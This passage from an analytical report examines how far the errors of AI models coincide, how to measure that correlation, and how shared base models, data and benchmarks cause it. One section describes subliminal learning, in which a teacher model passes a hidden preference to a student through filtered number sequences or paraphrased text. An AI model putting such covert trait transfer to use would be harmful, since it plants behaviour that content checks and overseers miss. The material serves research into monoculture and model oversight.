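Crowding-out can occur without a matching reward. When r is zero and the cost per unit is constant, each unit of public precision displaces exactly one unit of private precision. Each firm is as accurate as before, but the firms share more of their error.

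A single user with no rivals can also gather so much less information that their decisions get worse. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model a person who receives AI advice, decides how much further information to pay for, and then acts. In their example, a treatment greatly benefits the 10 percent of patients who are severely ill, slightly benefits the 30 percent who are low-risk, and harms the other 60 percent. Without AI, the clinician pays for some diagnostic information. With AI that identifies the severe cases perfectly, the clinician treats those patients and neither tests nor treats the rest, because treatment would harm most of them. The low-risk patients whom testing would have found now go untreated. The value of the decisions falls by about 17.6 percent, but the clinician is better off overall because they no longer pay for tests.

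The advice was accurate but incomplete, and just informative enough to stop the decision maker from looking for the rest. Chen and colleagues prove that such advice can't make decisions worse when there are only two possible states, such as ill or healthy, but can when there are three or more. Wherever some advice does harm, they can construct a series of increasingly informative advice that first worsens decisions and then improves them. Making advice easier to interpret can also make decisions worse. They recommend that audits of AI advice record follow-up tests and checks as well as final choices. Their model has one decision maker, but if many clinics used the same system, they would all have the same reason to stop testing the same kinds of patient.

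When people act in sequence, a shared signal can also stop them from revealing their own evidence. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* adds an AI label to a queue like the one in which Ann, Bob and Carol copied one another. Without the label, that queue settled on the right choice about 75 percent of the time. If people treat the label as slightly weaker than their own evidence, that figure can't rise above about 89 percent, even if the label is always right. If they all defer to the label from the start, their own evidence adds nothing and the queue is exactly as accurate as the label. Giving each person a label produced independently raises the limit on how much information survives, provided people give the labels enough weight to avoid a cascade.

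### What people do in the laboratory

Agents in Morris and Shin's model reason through every level of beliefs about others' beliefs, but people seem to stop early. The economists Camille Cornand and Frank Heinemann tested this in *Measuring agents' reaction to private and public information in games* (2014). They paired people and gave each person a private signal and an equally precise signal that both partners saw. When people were rewarded only for accuracy, they weighted the two signals equally. As the reward for matching their partner grew, they put more weight on the common signal, though the shift was smaller than the model predicts. Even when only matching was rewarded, they kept some weight on their private signals, which prevented full agreement.

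Cornand and Heinemann (2015), in *Limited higher order beliefs and the welfare effects of public information*, explain the results by the number of steps of reasoning players take. A level-1 player submits its best estimate, a level-2 player responds as if all the others were at level 1, and so on. Most people in the experiment were around level 2 or below. In the heat-pump example, level-1 firms would give the forecast a weight of 0.11, level-2 firms 0.19 and level-3 firms 0.23, approaching the model's 0.33 at higher levels. Their individual errors would be 0.111, 0.117 and 0.128, respectively. Since the firms' error without a forecast is 0.125, the forecast helps firms up to level 2 and harms level-3 firms.

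Cornand and Heinemann show that in Morris and Shin's model, a more precise public signal never raises individual error if nobody reasons beyond level 2, but it can from level 3. They also find that more public precision would help the mix of people in their experiment, but warn that a small proportion of players who reason through every level could reverse this. AI agents may reason through more or fewer steps than people do, so the experimental finding may not apply to them.

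The signals in that experiment were equally precise, whereas the harm in Morris and Shin's model comes from imprecise public signals. *The Predominant Role of Signal Precision in Experimental Beauty Contests* (Baeriswyl and Cornand, 2015) varied the public signal's precision in an experiment with 108 participants in groups of six. Each private signal fell within 10 of an unknown number, and the public signal fell within 5, 10 or 20 of it. Participants first estimated the number, then chose an answer in a game that rewarded both closeness to the number and matching the others' answers. The table gives the average weight on the public signal, with the model's prediction in brackets. The last column covers the groups with r = 0.85. The predictions differ from those of the earlier formulas because the signals' errors were spread evenly over each range.

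| Public signal | Estimating the number | Estimating and matching |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 | 0.72 (0.90) | 0.86 (0.98) |
| Within 10 | 0.51 (0.50) | 0.75 (0.87) |
| Within 20 | 0.36 (0.10) | 0.61 (0.41) |

When the public signal was better than the private one, people gave it less weight than predicted in both tasks. When the two were equally good, they gave it about the right weight in estimating the number and too little in the matching game. When it was poor, they gave it considerably more weight than predicted in both. The matching reward didn't cause this excess, because it raised the weight by only 0.25 where the model predicts 0.31, and people already gave the poor signal far too much weight when they were only estimating. Baeriswyl and Cornand conclude that misjudged precision may matter more than the overreaction Morris and Shin described. The bottom row shows that the laboratory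 evidence doesn't support assuming people will discount a weak shared source.

*Double Overreaction in Beauty-Contests With Information Acquisition* (Baeriswyl, Boun My and Cornand, 2019) reports a later experiment in which people again reacted less to public information than the theory predicts. It attributes this partly to limited reasoning and partly to people not paying attention to public announcements.

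Shared errors can do damage even if people give shared information no extra weight. Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*, asked 600 people in groups of four to estimate a room's temperature over 25 rounds. Everyone saw an accurate thermometer, though the instructions warned that it might be wrong, and from the second round they also saw one another's previous estimates. The software altered these estimates by up to 5 units either way. In some groups it altered each estimate separately for every person who saw it. In others it altered the estimate once, before storing it, so several people could see the same wrong number. Groups with the stored errors spent more rounds clustered tightly around a wrong value. Their members didn't follow one another more strongly, but the same degree of influence did more harm because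 it passed the same errors to several people.

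## Measuring how far the errors of AI models coincide

The formulas for the heat-pump firms treat the error correlation, ρ, as a known number, but measuring it takes many cases. If all 100 firms overestimate next year's sales, they may share a fault or may have had the same bad luck, and one year's figures aren't enough to tell which. Researchers therefore give several AI models the same few hundred or few thousand questions with known answers and compare the mistakes. Their results depend on what they count as a shared mistake and on the null model, the assumption about how often unrelated systems would agree.

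### One pair of models, four measures

Suppose two models answer 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Model A gets 80 right and model B gets 70. Both are right on 65 questions and both are wrong on 15, and on 9 of those 15 they choose the same wrong answer. If their errors were independent and all wrong options were equally likely to be chosen, they would on average both be right on 56 questions and both be wrong on 6, and they would choose the same wrong answer on 2 of those 6.

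| Measure | Models A and B | An unrelated pair |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement (same answer) | 74% | 58% |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 60% | 33% |
| Correlation of right-or-wrong marks | 0.49 | 0 |
| Accuracy-adjusted similarity (CAPA) | 0.38 | 0 |

**Raw agreement** can be measured without an answer key, but it rises as models improve, even if their mistakes have nothing in common. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two unrelated models, each 90 percent accurate, will agree on at least 81 percent of questions, because both will be right that often.

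**Agreement when both are wrong** avoids this problem, but it requires an answer key and a limited set of possible answers. It also does not measure how often the models fail together. If two models are both wrong on only one question in 100 and choose the same wrong option on that question, they score 100 percent.

**The correlation of right-or-wrong marks** reflects how often the models fail together, but it counts two different wrong answers as coinciding errors. Its maximum also depends on the models' accuracy. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a formula for this maximum. For A and B it is 0.76, because B makes 30 errors and at least 10 of them must fall on questions that A gets right. Their correlation of 0.49 is nearly two thirds of that.

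**CAPA**, the measure that Goel and colleagues propose, adjusts for accuracy and treats different wrong answers as disagreement. Its formula is

(c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the observed agreement and c_exp is the agreement expected from unrelated models with the same accuracy, whose wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options. For A and B this gives (0.74 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or 0.38. When models report a probability for each option, c_obs is the chance that answers drawn from each model's probabilities would match. A 51-to-49 preference then counts for less than a 99-to-1 preference. But two identical models that always give 50 percent to each of two options score zero, as if they were unrelated. Goel and colleagues limited their study to multiple-choice questions because researchers still lack a reliable way to compare free text.

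Most real work has no answer key. Gorbett and colleagues partly solve this by asking two models about a claim and its opposite, for instance that 61 is below 72 and that 61 is above 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so if both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses every case where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, since that looks the same as being right. In tests of 15 models, up to 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but the check could guarantee only that at least 11 percent were.

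### How often models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* applies the both-wrong measure to two public leaderboards. One covers 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42.3 percent of the time on average, compared with the 12.7 percent expected if they had picked wrong options at random. On the other leaderboard, which covers 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each, the figures were 60 percent and 33 percent. Every pair on the larger leaderboard, and 97.5 percent of pairs on the smaller one, agreed more often than expected from random choice.

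Some pairs of models almost always chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, which made up about 22 percent of all the questions. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the two models. Other pairs had a known connection, and the study also looks at which shared features predict high agreement.

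For ratings and other numerical answers, the usual measure is the correlation of residuals, the differences between each model's answers and the correct ones. In the same study, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and human labellers' ratings served as the correct answers. The correlation was about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies. But the human ratings contain errors too, and subtracting the same faulty rating from both models' answers creates a correlation. If the errors of the two models and the labeller are unrelated and equally large, the models' residuals will still have a correlation of 0.5.

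The multiple-choice results have a similar weakness, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If one option matches a common misconception, unrelated models will often choose it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) deals with this by setting a separate baseline for each question. Tieman and Markou tested 38 models on ten benchmarks, and for each pair they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question coincide. They take the questions that at least one of the two models gets wrong and score the pair by the share on which both give the same wrong answer. A and B have 35 such questions and give the same wrong answer on 9, or 26 percent. If other models' wrong answers coincide half the time, unrelated models with the same accuracy as A and B would score about 7 percent.

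Subtracting this baseline can remove agreement that an analyst looking for shared foundations would want to count. An option may be popular with the other 36 models because they all learned the same misconception from the same text.

### Allowing for hard questions

Unrelated models can fail together just because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions on a test are hard, and two models each get 95 percent of the easy questions and 45 percent of the hard ones right. Suppose also that their errors are independent among questions of equal difficulty. Both models will then be wrong on about 15 percent of all questions, whereas their overall accuracy of 70 percent would imply 9 percent if their errors were independent across the whole test. Their right-or-wrong marks will have a correlation of 0.30.

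Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much this matters. They used larger versions of the same two leaderboards, with 72 and 451 models, and a null model from educational testing called item response theory. Under this null model, an AI model of ability s answers a question correctly with probability Φ(as + d), where d measures how easy the question is, a measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the sum into a probability. After estimating these values from the data, they subtracted each predicted probability from the actual result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and correlated what was left.

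Allowing for difficulty shrank the measured correlations substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. The same null model without difficulty gave correlations slightly higher than those from the two earlier baselines in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and Goel and colleagues' work, so difficulty was responsible for the change.

Goel and colleagues considered whether question difficulty explains why more capable models make more similar mistakes. They judged that difficulty wasn't a significant problem, because models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. Jo and colleagues asked whether difficulty explains why models look similar in the first place, which can have a different answer.

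An analyst could also allow for separate abilities in mathematics, law and so on. Jo and colleagues prove that for any pattern of right and wrong answers, however strongly correlated, some null model in which the AI models are independent reproduces it exactly, so there is no natural point at which to stop adding such refinements.

The example pair illustrates the proof. The 100 questions fall into four types: 65 that both models get right, 15 that only A gets right, 5 that only B gets right, and 15 that both get wrong. Suppose the null model gives A and B each a success probability of 0 or 1 on each type. A question's type then determines both results, so once the type is known, neither result adds information about the other, and the models are independent by definition. The null model accounts for their joint failures by giving both models zero probability of success on 15 questions. With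 m models, this takes at most 2^m types.

A related theorem shows that if increasingly rich null models come arbitrarily close to fitting the data, the leftover correlation between any two AI models shrinks to zero. The researchers saw this on both leaderboards as they increased the number of separate abilities in the null model to 64. Finding no excess correlation is therefore weak evidence of independence if the null model was flexible enough to fit almost any data.

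### How similar models hide their similarity

Difficulty has to be estimated from the data, usually from how many models get a question wrong. If all the models tested share a blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard, and the null model will attribute the shared errors to difficulty.

Jo and colleagues demonstrated this by changing which models they included. When they fitted the null model to OpenAI's models alone, the correlations among those models fell to the level of noise, although the models probably share much of their design and training. As they added other companies' models, the correlations reappeared. Some questions that had looked impossible turned out to be hard only for OpenAI's models.

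The researchers repeated the test with 57 small models they had trained to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, a method that combines many decision trees, so they were likely to make similar mistakes. The random forests looked unrelated when analysed alone. Their correlation became visible after the researchers added other types of model, including 25 artificial ones that answered at random with a set success rate.

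Variety helps because many different estimates of ability and difficulty fit the data almost equally well when the models or the questions are too alike. The measured correlation then depends on which estimate the software returns. A further theorem limits how far apart these estimates can be. The limit is proportional to 1/√h, where h measures how much the models and questions vary in the direction in which they vary least, so it doubles if h falls to a quarter of its value.

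The two leaderboards lead to different conclusions. On the smaller one, a single ability score describes the models well. Jo and colleagues couldn't tell whether these models are close to independent once difficulty is accounted for, or so alike that the data can't show their similarity. On the larger one, which includes open models from many contributors, the models formed two clusters. Skill in different subjects didn't explain the clusters, but the models' origins seemed to, and the researchers conclude that some real monoculture exists in that group.

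Whether to allow for difficulty depends on the decision. To predict how accurate a panel's majority vote will be, a firm needs the plain correlation, because a joint error affects the vote in the same way whatever caused it. If the firm is considering replacing one of its models, it needs to know how much of the correlation a different model would remove, so it should allow for difficulty, estimated from as varied a set of models as it can find.

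### When luck looks like a shared error

Forecasts of yes-or-no events create a further problem, because the outcome depends partly on chance. Spiro calculated each model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. On the 568 questions, the correlation was 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, and about 0.75 between each of them and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for an average of 0.77. After Spiro removed 154 questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training, the average was 0.78. He concludes that the models behave like "a single oracle with noise".

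Two forecasters who always give the same answer have a correlation of 1 on this measure, even if their answers are right. For example, if both assign a 70 percent probability to events that do have a 70 percent chance of happening, both have an error of −0.3 when an event happens and 0.7 when it doesn't, though neither has made a mistake.

A forecaster's error is its own mistake plus the luck of the outcome, which is the same for every forecaster. If luck has a variance of w and each forecaster's mistakes have a variance of v, the errors of two forecasters with unrelated mistakes have a correlation of w/(w + v). This rises towards 1 as the mistakes shrink, so better forecasters have more correlated errors even when their mistakes are unrelated.

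Spiro's figures limit how much of the correlation luck can explain. The crowd on Metaculus, the forecasting site that supplied the questions, had a Brier score (the average squared error of a probability forecast) of 0.084, while the models scored between 0.161 and 0.183. The crowd's score includes the luck that remained when it made its forecasts, so w, the part of the error due to luck, can't be more than 0.084. With each model's average bias removed, its errors have a variance of about 0.16. Luck alone could therefore produce a correlation of up to about 0.5, and the models must share something else to reach 0.77. That may be ignorance more than bias, since the models saw only the question and some background, while people on the site could follow the news.

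Economists who study professional forecasters separate luck from individual error for this reason. *Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement* divides forecast errors into a part caused by shocks that hit everyone and a part specific to each forecaster. It shows that uncertainty is the sum of the forecasters' disagreement and the expected size of future shocks, so disagreement is a less reliable guide to uncertainty when conditions are unstable. If the government unexpectedly cut heat pump subsidies, all 100 firms would have overestimated sales, including those that had forecast well.

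*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) reports an error correlation of 0.96 among Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek in a live trading experiment that collected their daily Buy and Sell calls on 24 large stocks between February and November 2026. But in calm markets, about 97 percent of the cases where all three models made a call on the same stock were unanimous Buys. When all three call Buy, they are scored on the same price movement and are either all right or all wrong, so the correlation mostly reflects how often they agreed.

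Zhang's analysis also leaves out Hold recommendations. Sell made up 27.5 percent of DeepSeek's recommendations, but the comparison excluded every case in which another model recommended Hold. This probably removed much of the disagreement. A more informative figure is how often the unanimous Buys were right compared with how often the stocks rose anyway. In calm markets the difference was 8.6 percentage points, so the models' agreement carried some information, but much less than three independent opinions would.

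One way to avoid the problem is to compare the forecasts with each other and ignore the outcome. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) does this for 113 Metaculus questions, using a distance that is zero when two forecasts are identical. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were close to Gemini 3 Pro, while Grok 4 was further away despite similar accuracy. Luck can't affect this measure, but it shares a weakness with raw agreement, since two forecasters can be close because both are right.

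Spiro also tested whether the models' bias had spread to people. He compared the crowd's forecasts before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, using 179 questions that were open in both periods. The crowd had moved towards the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But the models' forecasts were partly right, so a crowd that was learning the truth would have moved in that direction anyway. With this taken into account, the crowd moved by an estimated 0.023 points for each point separating it from the models, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

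The test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size, and the data are compatible with any value from −0.027 to 0.073. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled and had less reason than most people to defer to a less accurate model. Spiro found that, before ChatGPT, the crowd had overestimated the same topics as the models later did (a correlation of 0.87 across five topics). He suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing, but five topics provide weak evidence at best.

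### From pairs to the whole group

All these measures compare two models at a time, and even exact values for every pair don't determine how often all the models in a group fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions, and every pair has an error correlation of zero. If the third model is wrong exactly when the other two are both right or both wrong, all three fail together on a quarter of the questions. If it is instead wrong whenever exactly one of the other two is wrong, and right otherwise, all three never fail together.

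In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 330 mathematics problems. The average correlation between the models' right-or-wrong marks was 0.53. Chen also calculated a tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that each model has a hidden score on every problem, that these scores follow a bell curve, and that a model gets a problem wrong when its score falls below a threshold. This gave 0.78 for the same results, so two studies can report very different numbers for the same mistakes if they use different correlations.

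With the correlation of 0.78, a standard statistical model predicted that all 67 models would fail together on 2.1 percent of the problems, but they did so on 5.2 percent. This was only 17 problems, and the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent, but even using a separate correlation for every pair raised the prediction only to 2.3 percent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar excess among nine models used as graders. Their average pairwise correlation was a moderate 0.39, yet all nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

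An analyst should check the scoring before attributing shared errors to the models, since an error in the answer key makes every model that answers correctly look wrong. The software that extracts the answers can also fail. Chen found that an early version had misjudged one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points, and regraded everything. Multiple-choice questions can hide joint failures, because when many models guess among four options, at least one will probably be right by luck. When Chen asked a set of graduate-level science questions without the options, all the models failed on the same 12.7 percent of them.

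A low correlation isn't enough to make a good partner either. Gorbett and colleagues show that the rate of joint errors is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates. For A and B, the first term is 6 percent and the second is 9 percent. Suppose a firm replaces B with a model whose correlation with A is only 0.35 but which is wrong 45 percent of the time. The joint error rate rises from 15 to 16 percent, because the newcomer's extra mistakes outweigh its greater independence.

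### A procedure for measuring ρ

The guidelines from Jo and colleagues can be turned into a short procedure for a firm that uses several AI models:

1. Collect a few hundred cases from the firm's own work, with answers that someone has checked, and run every model on all of them. For forecasts, record the forecasts as well as the outcomes.
2. Choose the null models before looking at the results, and write down what each one explains away. One should adjust only for accuracy and another should also allow for difficulty. A richer one needs a specific reason, such as known differences in skill between subjects.
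3. Vary the set of models. Estimate difficulty first from the firm's own models and then from a wider set that includes other developers and other kinds of model. If the correlation rises as the set widens, the firm's models were probably hiding a shared weakness.
4. Report the range of results with the reason for the differences, and count separately how often all the models failed together.

Suppose the errors of a firm's three models have a plain correlation of 0.49. The correlation falls to 0.30 after adjusting for question difficulty estimated from 40 varied models, and to 0.05 if difficulty is estimated from the firm's three models alone. The firm should use 0.49 to predict how well its three models will perform together. The 0.30 roughly indicates how much of the correlation comes from the firm's choice of models, and the 0.05 mostly reflects that three models are too few to tell a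 hard question from a shared blind spot.

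## Tracing shared errors to base models, data and benchmarks

A firm whose AI models fail together needs to know why before it changes anything. Switching one product to a different base model will help if the errors come from the base model, but not if every available base model learned the same mistake from the same web pages. The causes are hard to separate because they usually occur together: two products built on one base model also share its training text, and their developers have probably tuned them to the same benchmarks. The best evidence comes from experiments that change one of these factors and hold the others fixed.

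### Shared base models

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which is that systems that share components such as training data or a base model will more often all fail the same people. To measure this, they divide the rate at which all the systems fail the same person by the rate expected if their failures were independent. For example, if two hiring systems each wrongly reject 10 percent of applicants, and their errors are independent, both will wrongly reject the same 1 percent on average. If both wrongly reject the same 3 percent, the ratio is 3.

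To test the hypothesis on base models, the researchers trained classifiers to spot earrings or necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some started from CLIP, a base model trained on a much larger set of web images and captions, while others learned from the celebrity photographs alone. The classifiers built on CLIP had fewer shared failures than the others, contrary to the hypothesis. The researchers suspect that the classifiers without a base model had all picked up the quirks of one collection of photographs, and that CLIP's broader training protected the others from this. Systems without a shared base model may therefore still make correlated errors if their developers rely on the same narrow data.

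Shared failures also depended on how developers adapted the base model. Adding a simple classifier on top of an unchanged base model led to more shared failures than fine-tuning all of its parameters, both with CLIP and with RoBERTa, a base model for text. But a method that left 99.92 percent of RoBERTa's parameters unchanged led to about the same level of shared failures as full fine-tuning. The proportion of a base model that stays the same therefore doesn't reliably predict how much of its error remains. Cursor's estimate that a quarter of Composer 2's computing went into the base probably doesn't predict this any better.

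*Picking on the Same Person* uses small, controlled experiments, whereas *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* looks for patterns among hundreds of existing models. Its regression estimates how each feature of a pair of models changes the rate at which they choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, with the other measured features held constant.

| Feature of the pair | Larger leaderboard (349 models) | Smaller leaderboard (71 models) |
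|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same architecture | +7.6 points | not available |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

Models with the same architecture, meaning the same network design, often descend from one base model, but a developer can also train a new model with an old design. On the larger leaderboard, models of similar size also agreed more. In the résumé ratings, the effect of coming from the same company was too small to distinguish from zero.

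The regression can't isolate the effect of the base model, because a company tends to reuse its data and training methods as well. The last row shows that high accuracy adds about six times as much agreement as a shared developer does on the smaller leaderboard, which concentrates on large companies' models. Buyers who pick the best model from each of several companies may therefore get less variety than they would expect from the brand names.

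### Traits that pass between related models

A common base can also help errors spread after pre-training. Developers often train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Cloud and colleagues found that this can pass on traits that the output doesn't mention, an effect they called subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, researchers make the teacher favour an animal and have it write sequences of numbers. They discard anything that isn't a number and train the student on the rest. The student then names that animal more often when asked for its favourite.

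In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested what the two models need to have in common. They used small models from the Pythia family, whose developers had trained several versions on the same text but varied its order and the random starting weights. The table shows how many students ended up with a stronger preference than every control student, and how much the preference typically rose among those students.

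| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| The whole base model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect is far stronger when models share a base model, but it also occurs when they don't. In a second family, OLMo, the median rise was 9.6 points when models had the same base model and between 2 and 4 points when they shared only their starting weights, only their training text, or neither.

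*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for how a student model can pick up a teacher's preference from numbers the teacher wrote. Instructing a model to love cats shifts its internal activity in a roughly constant direction. This shift makes the model favour cats and, as a side effect, slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student that starts as a copy of the same model can learn to imitate those numbers by making the same shift, which also gives it the preference for cats. In a different model, that direction usually has different side effects. When the researchers removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, students picked up almost none of the preference.

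The effect can be fragile. In one test in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a student mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers when given the same background instructions as in training, but in only 13 percent without them. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect disappeared when they retrained all of a model's parameters instead of a small added set. Tang and colleagues found it after full retraining, though in a much smaller model. The wolf test also measured a preference rather than a factual error. The experiments show that products with a common base could come to share faults through this effect, but not how often this happens with real faults.

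### Shared data

Bommasani and colleagues isolated the effect of data more successfully than that of base models. Using US census records, they trained separate models to predict whether a person had a job, had health insurance, or had an income above a multiple of the poverty line. The three models learned either from the same people or each from different people in the same population. They ran a similar test on German credit records. Models that learned from the same people generally shared more failures than models that learned from different people, although the error rates were nearly identical. There were exceptions, and the gap closed as the training sets grew.

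That last result doesn't mean that large datasets make models independent. As two random samples from one population grow, both come to resemble the population, including any misconceptions common in it. Two companies could train models on entirely different web pages, and both models could still learn the same false belief. The experiment couldn't detect this, because both conditions drew on the same population.

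The evidence that shared web text itself causes similar errors is weaker. Spiro suggests overlapping web text, similar training on human feedback and similar network designs as possible reasons why forecasts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models had such similar errors, but his data can't separate their effects. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) compares what four companies' models report about 300 writing systems and finds that they depart from the expected answers in similar ways. It attributes this to their training text, since the companies used different designs and training procedures. But the models may also have had similar feedback training, and obscure scripts are hard for all of them.

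Some errors may come from mistakes that people already make. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models the same trivia and science questions many times and counted the errors that a model repeated every time. Larger models made about as many of these repeated errors as smaller models did, but far fewer inconsistent ones. The researchers suggest that common misconceptions in the training data could be one cause of the repeated errors, but they didn't test this.

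One of their own findings makes it doubtful that popular misconceptions explain most repeated errors. A Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions on which a Qwen model repeated an error. If misconceptions were the main cause, the overlap should probably be larger. However, the Llama model was five times the size and may have known more. The questions were also open-ended, which allows more wrong answers than multiple choice does. A direct test would compare models' wrong answers with those that people gave before the models existed. Spiro's comparison with forecasters before ChatGPT is a start, but it covers only five topics.

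A test's format can also produce a pattern that looks like a shared gap in knowledge. If several questions depend on the same fact, models that lack it should get all of them wrong. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for such groups in the answers of 24 models. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern came from a preference for particular answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the question, and most of it depended on one small Llama model.

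Models also learn from text that other models wrote. If that text contains wrong answers, a student model may learn them, but checking the content may not reveal everything the student will pick up. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a teacher model with a preference for one animal paraphrased ordinary text without changing its meaning. Training on the paraphrases raised a student model's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. The preference rose even when the text expressed dislike of the animal.

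Habits can pass from people to models and back. Programmers often set a "seed" so that a program produces the same random numbers each time. The choice of seed usually doesn't matter, and many people use 42, a joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied 61,565 programs submitted to contests on the website Kaggle. Among those that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 40 percent when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 to 92 percent in May 2026. AI assistants probably learned the habit from human code, and later models may learn it from code that assistants helped write.

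The programs' wording also became more alike, but Burtch found no clear sign that the contestants' methods did. He suggests this is because people tell the assistant which method to use and leave the details to it. If so, shared errors are most likely in the choices people don't specify.

### Shared benchmarks

A developer can train many versions of a model and release the one with the best benchmark score. If rivals use the same benchmark, they all select for agreement with its answer key, including its mistakes. Suppose the key is wrong on one question in 50. A version that matches the key on every question will score two percentage points higher than one that answers every question correctly, so selection favours versions with the same false answers.

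Competition can add to this pressure. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) describes a model in which developers choose which capabilities to invest in. A common leaderboard can lead them all to invest in the same capabilities, although differences in developers' strengths can lead them to specialise instead. This is a theoretical result about capabilities, and two AI systems with the same capabilities can still make different mistakes.

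Speech recognition provides the most direct evidence. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on European Parliament recordings from VoxPopuli, a popular benchmark whose official transcripts contain many errors. For example, the transcripts often leave out an audible "thank you" before "Mr President". The six models with the best scores reproduced between 18 and 30 percent of these errors, while every model with a clearly worse score reproduced 10 percent or fewer.

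The models could detect the missing words, since many of them made far fewer of these errors when a generic synthetic voice read the same sentences. Adding eight seconds of ordinary conversation to the end of a real recording also largely removed the errors in five models, but adding another parliamentary clip did not. The models had apparently learned to recognise the benchmark's recordings and follow its transcribers' habits.

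Even this doesn't separate the benchmark's effect from that of the training data. VoxPopuli also includes training recordings, from which models could have learned the transcribers' habits. The researchers, who work for the voice-AI company Hume, can't tell whether the cause was selection by benchmark score, leaked test data, memorisation or something else. But they found that the models reproduced no more errors for speakers who also appeared in the training recordings, so overlapping speakers alone don't explain the result.

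Older evidence also leaves it unclear whether models make the same errors because they share training data or because they share a benchmark. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85 percent of the images, compared with the 62 percent expected from their accuracies if their errors were independent. But ImageNet classifiers normally share training photographs as well as a test. On another image benchmark, similarity was also high among models whose settings the researchers had chosen at random, which repeated tuning to test scores can't fully explain.

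Developers may also tune models to benchmarks less than critics suppose. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates models' abilities using two groups of benchmarks, those that developers were thought to optimise for and others, and finds no statistically significant sign of such optimisation when it compares the results. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) finds that older benchmarks are worse at separating the top models. Repeated tuning could cause this, but the study doesn't identify the cause. Two models with the same score may still fail on different questions.

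No study appears to have measured how much shared benchmarks add to shared errors beyond the effect of shared data. Researchers could test this by training groups of models on separate data and picking two versions from each group, one by its score on a benchmark common to all groups and the other by its score on a benchmark that only that group uses. If the versions picked with the common benchmark shared more mistakes on new questions than the versions picked with separate benchmarks, the common benchmark would be responsible for the difference.

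### Why the best models may err alike

In the regression, more accurate models agree more when they are wrong, and shared companies and architectures don't explain this pattern. One possible reason is that capable models come to organise information in the same way. A model turns each image or sentence into a list of numbers, called a representation, and similar things usually get similar lists. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) report that vision and language models measure the distances between things in increasingly similar ways as the models grow. They argue that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

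Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that common measures of similarity rise with network size, even without real convergence. They corrected for this by shuffling the data to measure how much similarity arises by chance. Most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement then disappeared. Models still agreed on which things are close neighbours, but not on how close they are. Two models might both place "wolf" next to "dog", but at quite different distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures of local and overall similarity differ in what they compare, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

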